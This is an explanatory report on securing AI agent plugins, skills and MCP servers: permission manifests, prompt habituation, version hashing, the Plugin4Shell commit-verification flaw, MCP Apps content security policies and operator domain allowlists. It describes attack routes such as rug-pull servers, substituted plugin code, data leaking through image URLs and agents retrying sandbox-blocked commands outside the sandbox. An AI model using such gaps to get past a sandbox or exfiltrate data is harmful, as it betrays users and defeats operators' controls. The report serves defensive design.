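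Li and colleagues likewise argue that, in general, inspecting a skill's contents does not reveal everything the skill will cause an agent to do across all possible requests. They add that checking whether instructions stay within the skill's purpose would require a more precise statement of that purpose than the skill's description gives.

For a skill written in prose, the manifest is therefore more useful as a limit than as a prediction. A reviewer can decide whether it is reasonable for a skill that adds up invoices to contact one exchange-rate service, and the host can hold the agent to that limit, even though the reviewer cannot establish that the skill will try to contact only api.rates.example.

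Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces or independent assessors should produce their own profile of each plugin instead of relying on the plugin author's account. The profile would list the inferred capabilities, the evidence for each and any uncertainty. The assessor would sign it and tie it to the version they inspected. The signature would identify the assessor but would not guarantee that the assessment was complete. Users would still have more than the author's word when deciding whether to install a plugin. The team has not built such a system.

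### How people respond to permission prompts

Much of the evidence on permission prompts comes from phones. Until 2015, Android showed users an app's full list of permissions before installation. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android later began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first used them.

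Agents also ask for approval during use, and far more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of the reports, the action had been approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the study looked only at incidents, it can't show what share of approvals are mistakes.

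Evidence from a related task also suggests that reviewers' attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the least to the most experienced tenth of reviews, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. The study attributes the change to habit and a growing workload. Some reviewers may have learned which agents produce good code, though that would not explain why they took longer to respond.

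*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in, so frequent approval doesn't necessarily mean that users have stopped paying attention.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, then saw the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. An enforced domain list is clearer because it blocks a refused domain whichever command the agent tries, provided all of the plugin's traffic passes through the filter.

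Giving users better choices may reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that offers users limits instead of "allow" or "always allow". When an agent first searches a sales folder, the user can permit all searches within that folder. The program then prompts the user again only if the agent tries to search somewhere else, such as the whole home directory. On 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved.

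In a test with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary interface, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The results are encouraging, but the group was small. ConLeash also assumes that MCP servers are not malicious, so it helps when an honest plugin has broader access than the task needs, but not when the plugin's author is lying.

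An enforced manifest could remove many prompts, because the host can allow declared actions and refuse the rest. But users would then make the decision in a single prompt at installation, the kind that most Android users ignored in 2012. The prompt would have to be short and list unusual entries first, such as an unfamiliar domain or access to a password.

### Approving one version

A careful decision about version 1.0.0 of a plugin may not hold for version 1.1.0. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a "rug pull", in which a server earns users' trust and later changes its behaviour, for example by sending data to an attacker's address. Non-malicious plugins also change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest releases of MCP servers and found that authors had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

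A host can tie an approval to one version of a plugin with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the plugin's files. Changing a single character changes the hash. The host stores the hash when the user approves the plugin and computes it again before loading the files. If the two hashes differ, the approval no longer applies.

Used alone, this rule asks the user to approve every corrected spelling mistake, which is a good way to train people to click "yes". A gentler rule combines the hash with the manifest. The host detects every change with the hash, but asks the user again only if the new manifest permits something that the user has not approved:

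> ask again if D(new) ⊄ D(approved).

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) measured how many questions such a rule avoids across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. MCP has no manifest of files and domains, so they compared the tools' input schemas, which determine what an agent can ask a tool to do. In one release of the Desktop Commander server, for instance, the tool for running commands gained a setting that lets the agent choose the shell. Every old request still worked, but the agent could now run commands in a way the user had not approved.

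| When the host asks again about an existing tool | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| After any change to its schema or description | 2,004 |
| After any change to its schema | 1,197 |
| Only if the new schema might permit something new | 645 |
| Only if some old requests would stop working | 617 |

The last two rules lead to nearly the same number of questions, but about different changes. The rule based on old requests would have missed 412 changes that let the agent ask for something new, including the one in Desktop Commander. Most were probably harmless, such as a new option for the number of results. The team checked by hand and found at least 76 changes to settings that matter for security, such as the address where a tool sends its output.

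The saving is smaller than the table suggests, because every rule would also require a question about each of the 907 tools that authors added. With those included, asking only when a schema might permit something new reduces the total from 2,104 questions to 1,552, about 26%. That is still an average of 2.7 questions per update, though a host could combine each update's questions into one prompt. The sample was too small, and too dominated by a few busy servers, to give a rate for MCP servers in general.

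Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found that six did not ask for approval again when a tool's schema became more permissive. They could not determine whether the other two did. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

Comparing two manifests should be easier than comparing two schemas, but the host can still misjudge deletions. In a test, an earlier version of Ameur and colleagues' rule automatically accepted 27 of 330 more permissive changes, mostly because it overlooked the effect of removing a field. Similarly, deleting a deny_write line that protected the agent's memory files makes a manifest shorter but gives the plugin more access. The host therefore has to compare what the two manifests permit rather than count added lines.

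### An update that adds one domain

Suppose version 1.1.0 of the invoice plugin can use a second server when the first is unavailable. The network part of the manifest changes as follows, with the other fields left out:

```diff
   network:
     - host: api.rates.example
+    - host: backup.rates.example
+      required: false
+      reason: Gets exchange rates when the main server is down.
```

The host could handle the update in four steps:

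1. It downloads version 1.1.0 without replacing version 1.0.0, and finds that the hash has changed.
2. It compares the new manifest with the permissions the user approved and finds one addition, backup.rates.example.
3. It shows the user that domain and the author's reason, without repeating the files and the key that the user has already approved.
4. If the user agrees, it stores the new hash and the longer list. If the user refuses, it can still run version 1.1.0 with the old list, because the new entry is optional.

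When a user installs a skill, Tank saves its permissions in a separate file. When the user updates the skill, Tank shows any permissions added or removed and asks whether to continue. In an example from Tank's documentation, an update adds drive.google.com to a spreadsheet skill's permissions and removes permission to write to a cache folder.

The next table shows which other updates to version 1.0.0 would lead to a question.

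| Change in the update | Ask again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions | No | The permissions are the same |
| Stops using RATES_API_KEY | No | The plugin has fewer permissions |
| Replaces api.rates.example with *.rates.example | Yes | The pattern covers more servers |
| Permits POST as well as GET | Yes | The plugin can submit data in a new way |
| Puts the user's invoice totals in its requests to api.rates.example | No | The manifest is the same |

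The last row shows the drawback of asking less often. The new code sends private data to a service that previously received none, and the user sees no prompt because the domain was already on the list. Asking after every change would have produced a prompt, but few users could have found the problem by reading the code. A marketplace that reviews each release is more likely to find it. Without such a review, the approved list limits where the new code can send data, and the user depends on the plugin's author for everything else.

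The host should also record refusals. If a user refused access to backup.rates.example in version 1.1.0, and the host compared version 1.1.1 only with what 1.1.0 declared, it would treat the domain as already permitted and grant access despite the refusal.

### What a hash does not cover

A hash covers the files that the host used to compute it. Plugins often depend on material that arrives later:

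- An unpinned package can change while the hash of the script that installs it stays the same.
- Instructions can send the agent to a web page whose owner rewrites it after the review, as Air Security did with its test skill.
- A remote MCP server runs on its owner's machine, where the host can't see the code. The owner can change what a tool does and leave its name, description and schema alone.

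In a staged demonstration, Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's behaviour without changing its schema, and none of the rules they compared detected it.

A plugin author can bring most packages under the hash by listing each one's exact version and hash in a lockfile, which the package installer checks before it installs anything. The author can also put documentation in the plugin's folder. Nothing similar works for a remote server, or for web pages that a plugin has to read because their content changes, such as exchange rates.

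If a local plugin's package changes unnoticed, its file and domain limits still apply. With a remote MCP server, the host can limit what the agent sends, but not where the server sends it next.

### Plugin4Shell

A hash also protects the user only if the host checks it against the files before running them. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents had omitted this check.

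Many plugins have no fixed version. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever its author has most recently published. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning the plugin to a commit, a snapshot of its code that the version-control system Git identifies by a 40-character hash. Every user should then receive the same code that the reviewer read.

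AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The attacker could be a dishonest author or someone who had taken over an honest author's account. The attack could succeed even if the marketplace did everything correctly and the victim clicked on nothing.

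*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a short fix in which the agent checks which commit it actually has and stops if that differs from the pin. AIR notified all four vendors in June 2026, and their responses varied.

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed the fix in August |
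| GitHub Copilot | No fix as of late September |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the program |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention the repair, so users who read them to decide whether to update could not tell that it mattered. AIR has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, but OpenAI's public changelog does include a new check of plugin commits.

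File and domain limits could have reduced the damage from such an attack if the host used a separate copy of the permissions that the user had approved, as Tank's design does. The substituted code could then have contacted only the domains on the old list. If the host instead read the manifest from the newly installed folder, the attacker could have replaced the manifest along with the code and declared any domain.

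## Who should set the allowed domains?

Either the plugin's author or the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, such as a company's IT department or an individual user, can write the list of domains that a filter allows. Authors know which services their plugins call, while operators know which data they have to protect and which outside services they trust. A shared standard could define how to combine the two lists, but no standard does this yet for a plugin's own code.

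### The author declares and the host enforces

MCP Apps, an extension to MCP, already works this way. An MCP server normally returns text and structured data, but with this extension it can also supply a panel, a small web page that the host displays inside the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* lists charts, forms, video players and live logs as typical uses.

Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the proposal in November 2025. Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote it with the creators of MCP-UI, an earlier project with the same purpose. It became final on January 28, 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Working Group Charter*. Seven products supported it by April, including Claude, ChatGPT, VS Code and Cursor, according to *MCP Apps* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which governs both MCP and Agent Skills.

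The author of a panel can declare four kinds of address, which Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* defines as follows.

| Field | What the listed addresses may do | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| connectDomains | Exchange data with the panel's scripts | No outside connections |
| resourceDomains | Supply images, scripts, stylesheets, fonts and media | No outside resources |
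| frameDomains | Appear as web pages embedded in the panel | No embedded pages |
| baseUriDomains | Serve as the starting point for the panel's relative links | Only the panel's own address |

The host turns these lists into a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that the browser applies to a page. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the official specification, requires the host to build this policy from the declared domains and block all others. The host may restrict the panel further but may never allow an undeclared domain.

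Suppose the weather plugin displays its forecast on a map. The panel fetches the forecast from api.weather.example and the map pictures from tiles.maps.example, so the author declares:

```json
"_meta": {
  "ui": {
    "csp": {
      "connectDomains": ["https://api.weather.example"],
      "resourceDomains": ["https://tiles.maps.example"]
    }
  }
}
```

Following the specification's template, the host would produce this policy:

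```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://tiles.maps.example;
style-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://tiles.maps.example;
connect-src 'self' https://api.weather.example;
img-src 'self' data: https://tiles.maps.example;
font-src 'self' https://tiles.maps.example;
media-src 'self' data: https://tiles.maps.example;
frame-src 'none';
object-src 'none';
base-uri 'self';
```

If a script in the panel tries to send the user's home town to attacker.example, the browser blocks the request because connect-src does not list that domain. But the script could put the home town in an image URL on tiles.maps.example, and the browser would send it to the map service when requesting the image. Listing a domain in resourceDomains therefore lets the panel send data to that domain as well as load resources from it. The author needed only images, but the same field also allows scripts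 from the map service.

The main work for authors is finding every address the panel uses. An ordinary web page can load its scripts from the site it came from, but a panel has no such site. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* tells authors to declare every address, including "localhost" while they test on their own machines. Some services accept browser requests only from approved sites. To use these services, the author must give the panel a fixed address, in a format that differs between hosts.

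Software can set some of the allowed domains. mcp-use's *Content Security Policy* describes a developer framework that adds the MCP server's own address to each panel's list. The framework also has a setting that adds the same extra domains to every panel. This is quicker than declaring domains for each panel separately, but it gives panels domains that only other panels need.

### What the panel's policy leaves open

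The browser's policy restricts the panel but not the MCP server behind it, and the panel can call that server's tools through the host. A weather panel that declared no domains could pass the user's home town to its MCP server, which could send it anywhere its own environment allows. If the MCP server runs locally without a sandbox, a malicious author could use it to steal data without the panel.

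The panel can also ask the host to open a link in the user's browser, and the link's address can contain data. Salomon and colleagues let the host refuse such requests but do not require it to check the link against the declared domains.

A host may also receive the domain list too late to show it to the user before the panel is needed. Authors can put the list in the catalogue of panels that the host reads when it connects, in the response that delivers the panel, or in both. If the two lists differ, the one delivered with the panel applies. This rule helps authors whose domains depend on the request, but a user could approve one domain at connection and later get a panel that declares five. The host could compare the lists and ask about the additions, as it would for a plugin update, though the specification does not require this.

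There is also not yet a finished official test of whether hosts follow the rules. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol charter still listed the validator and the formal security model as work in progress.

### Older platforms with declared domains

Figma, a design program, has a networkAccess field in its plugin manifest. Plugin authors list the allowed domains, write "none" for a plugin that works offline, or use an asterisk for unrestricted access. An author who uses the asterisk must also give a reason. Plugins that need unrestricted access are therefore still possible, but requesting it takes slightly more work than listing specific domains.

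Atlassian's Forge, a platform for extending workplace programs such as Jira, goes further because its manifest covers backend code as well as the interface. Authors declare outside addresses separately for each. Adding an address creates a new major version, which an administrator has to approve before the upgrade. Forge can restrict backend code because Atlassian runs it on its own platform. An agent's host could restrict a local MCP server in the same way, but not one that runs on its author's machines.

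### The operator sets one list

Most coding agents with a domain filter take the list of allowed domains from the operator and ignore what plugins declare. In Claude Code, the list starts empty, and the user or an administrator fills it in. According to Anthropic's documentation, other settings determine what happens when a shell command contacts an unlisted domain.

| Claude Code's settings | Connection to an unlisted domain |
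|---|---|
| Sandbox off (the default) | No domain filter |
| Sandbox on, ordinary permission prompts | Claude Code asks the user |
| Sandbox on, all permission prompts bypassed | Allowed |
| Sandbox on, strictAllowlist | Refused |
| Sandbox on, allowManagedDomainsOnly | Refused, and only the administrator's entries count |

Without the last setting, Claude Code combines the entries from different settings files, so each developer can allow domains beyond those the administrator lists.

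When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code reports the refused domain to the model, which may then try to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Normally someone has to approve this. But if the user has a standing rule that allows every curl command, the rule also covers curl retries, which then run with no domain filter and no prompt. An administrator can turn off retries outside the sandbox.

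Even the strictest settings cover only shell commands. For users who also want to confine MCP servers, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends other arrangements, including the sandbox runtime, a separate program in beta that can enclose all of Claude Code. The runtime blocks all network access until the user configures it. The user then has to allow api.anthropic.com, because the agent cannot work without its model. Every MCP server in the same sandbox can also reach that domain, so a malicious one could in principle send data to an attacker's account there. The user can avoid this by running an MCP server in a separate sandbox with its own list of allowed domains.

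An organisation cannot require the sandbox runtime through Claude Code's settings, because the shell sandbox is the only isolation that Claude Code enforces for an administrator. Anthropic describes its example container, whose firewall blocks unapproved domains, as a convention because nothing in Claude Code stops a developer from working outside it. Companies that want all MCP servers behind the filter need either device-management software or Anthropic's cloud sessions, where a proxy applies a default allowlist.

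Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, similarly lets administrators set allowlists and blocklists for a whole organisation, according to its documentation. Once there is an allowlist, the sandbox's proxy allows access only to the domains on it. Administrators can also force the file sandbox on for every user of the command-line program. Users can still change some sandbox settings, but the documentation mentions a possible future mode that would stop them.

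On Windows, Claude Code's shell sandbox runs only inside a Linux environment that Windows can host. If a company makes Devin's sandbox compulsory, its Windows users cannot run Devin's command-line program.

### What an operator can judge without a declaration

An operator's allowlist needs no cooperation from plugin authors, so it works today with the many plugins that declare nothing, including skills written entirely in prose. It is also the better defence against dishonest authors, who can declare their own domains but cannot add them to the operator's list.

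An administrator who blocks all network access knows that a plugin cannot send customer records over the network, whatever the plugin is for. Li and colleagues' objection that nobody can judge a sandbox for a plugin that never stated its needs is therefore partly too strong. But without a declaration, the administrator cannot tell whether the limits are too tight for the plugin to work or looser than it needs.

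Suppose a company's filter blocks a connection to backup.rates.example. The administrator may not know which plugin made the request, whether an attacker caused it, or what will stop working without it. If enough employees complain, the administrator will probably add the domain to the allowed list. If the whole agent shares one list, every other plugin can then use the domain too, and the list tends to grow toward every domain that any plugin has ever needed. With a manifest, the administrator could see that the invoice plugin had declared the domain as a backup source of exchange rates, and could allow it for that plugin alone.

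Individual users are less equipped than companies to set the allowed domains. If a prompt shows only an unfamiliar domain, they have to judge whether the plugin needs it, which the plugin's author already knows. For them, a declared list that a marketplace has reviewed is probably a better starting point than an empty list and a series of prompts.

Li and colleagues suggest that hosts decide how strictly to isolate each plugin based on the needs it declares. A plugin that declared no network access could run without it, while one with broader needs would get a looser sandbox. Operators would not have to design a separate sandbox for every plugin, but developers would have an incentive to declare more than their plugins need unless the operator set an upper limit.

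### Should a standard make declarations mandatory?

The Agent Skills standard defines an allowed-tools field but not what hosts must do with it, so hosts can handle it differently. Li and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Claude Code applied the field, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, did not read it. The same skill therefore ran with different permissions in two products from one company. Later releases may have removed this difference, but the October 2026 specification still permits it.

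Li and colleagues argue that such a field can be worse than none. A reviewer may test a skill on a host that enforces the declaration, and a user may then install it on one that ignores it, wrongly believing the limit applies. The danger would be greater with a domain list than with allowed-tools, because a host that ignores a list of permitted domains leaves the network open, while one that ignores a list of pre-approved tools may only show extra prompts.

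They therefore want the specification to require capability declarations, and they want a test suite that checks whether hosts honour them. They see two difficulties. The first is that strict requirements could limit what skills can do, while loose ones would achieve little. The second is that the foundation's members ship their own products, so a conformance rule is effective only if those members adopt it.

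The first difficulty is most serious for open-ended plugins, such as a research plugin that reads whatever website the user names. Requiring a finite list of domains would exclude these plugins, but accepting an asterisk instead would let any author avoid listing domains.

Pelov discusses a similar problem in the July 2026 internet draft. MCP has no way to distinguish "bounded" tools from open-ended ones. A bounded tool has schemas that fully describe its inputs, outputs and errors, so a program can decide whether a call conforms. Other tools, such as those that answer questions in ordinary language, are open-ended by design. MCP accepts vague schemas as well as complete ones, and a host cannot tell whether a missing detail means "not applicable" or "not stated". A cautious host must therefore treat every tool as open-ended.

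Pelov asks whether tool authors should be able to opt in to a bounded class while open-ended tools remain available. The draft concerns tool-call schemas, not network access, but the same division would suit domain lists. The invoice plugin's author could commit to a complete list, and the research plugin's author could declare that it needs the whole web. A host could then give the research plugin access to websites but not to private files, instead of rejecting it or trusting it as much as the others.

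MCP Apps has a simpler solution for panels. Authors can omit the domain fields, but hosts must enforce them and treat a missing field as no network access. Only authors whose panels need the network have to declare domains, and their panels won't work until they do. Applying the same rule to skills and local MCP servers would avoid most of the weakness of an optional field without adding work for authors whose plugins never use the network.

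But it would be harder for hosts to obey. Every browser can already apply a content security policy to a page, but to confine a local program, the host needs a sandbox from the operating system and a way to isolate plugins from each other. If a standard required this of every host now, Claude Code and Devin would have to use containers or virtual machines on Windows, or refuse to run local plugins there. A standard could instead require a host that cannot enforce a declaration to tell the user so before installation.

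### Where the standards stand in December 2026

None of the current specifications has a binding list of domains for a plugin's own code.

| Standard or proposal | Status | Treatment of network domains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills | Specification as of October 24, 2026 | No field; authors can mention network needs in free text |
| MCP | Specification of July 28, 2026 | No field for the domains an MCP server contacts |
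| MCP Apps | Final since January 28, 2026 | Authors declare the panel's domains and hosts must block the rest |
| Pelov's draft | Published July 3, 2026; expires January 4, 2027 | None; it asks questions about tool schemas |

Pelov's draft is a long way from a standard. It is one person's submission, it deliberately proposes no mechanism, and it will lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Pelov has built a prototype in which each declaration has a fixed digest and the software refuses a call if the declaration has changed, so the idea can at least be implemented. The draft's open questions include who should attest that a tool behaves as declared and which standards body should take up the problem.

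Until the Agent Skills specification adopts one of the proposed header fields, a company that writes its own skills and controls its own host could keep a domain list under the metadata field. The specification recommends distinctive key names there to avoid clashes. Using the metadata field this way for public skills would produce several incompatible lists.

### Combining the author's list with the operator's

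Authors and operators do not have to compete for control of the list. If D is the set of domains the author declares and O is the set the operator permits, the host can allow only the domains in both:

> allowed = D ∩ O.

MCP Apps lets a host restrict a panel's declared domains further and keep global allowlists and blocklists. For whole plugins, a company might permit only api.rates.example, api.weather.example and its own internal sites under *.corp.example.

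| Plugin | Domains the author declares | Domains the plugin can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice plugin 1.1.0 | api.rates.example, backup.rates.example | api.rates.example |
| Weather plugin | api.weather.example | api.weather.example |
| Dishonest GIF maker | attacker.example | None |
| Web research plugin | Any domain | All three of the company's destinations |

The invoice plugin could also have contacted the weather service and the internal sites if only the company's list had applied, and the author's list alone would have let the GIF maker contact the attacker.

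At installation, the host can also show the administrator which domains the author declares but the operator does not permit (D \ O). For the invoice plugin, this set contains only backup.rates.example. The administrator can then see that the backup won't work before the main exchange-rate service fails and employees notice. If the manifest marks one of these domains as required, the host should block the installation and name the domain.

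The plugin also needs to receive the list of domains the host has approved. In MCP Apps, the host can send this list to a panel when the panel starts. The weather panel could then hide its map if the company had blocked tiles.maps.example, instead of showing an empty rectangle.

A host can check each connection against both lists and allow it only if both match. This avoids working out the intersection in advance, which would be awkward when both lists contain wildcards. Two filters in a row, in either order, allow the same domains. Anthropic explains that when a company has its own proxy, Claude Code checks a connection against its allowlist and then passes it to that proxy, which can apply a second list. The company has to make sure it is adding a filter and not replacing one, because another Claude Code setting sends traffic from commands straight to a custom proxy without applying Claude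 Code's own domain lists.

The intersection is only as precise as the host's ability to tell plugins apart. If several skills share one agent and the host cannot attribute their connections, the best it can do is combine their declarations first:

> allowed = O ∩ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ).

The invoice and weather skills could then use each other's domains, though neither could go beyond the company's list.

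Plugins without a manifest need a separate rule. To keep old plugins working, a host might let them use everything in O until their authors write declarations. But a plugin that declared one domain would then get less access than one that declared nothing, which would discourage authors from writing manifests. Treating a missing manifest as an empty list avoids this problem but breaks every old plugin that uses the network. A workable compromise is to default to the empty list and let the operator grant exceptions to named plugins, each with an expiry date.
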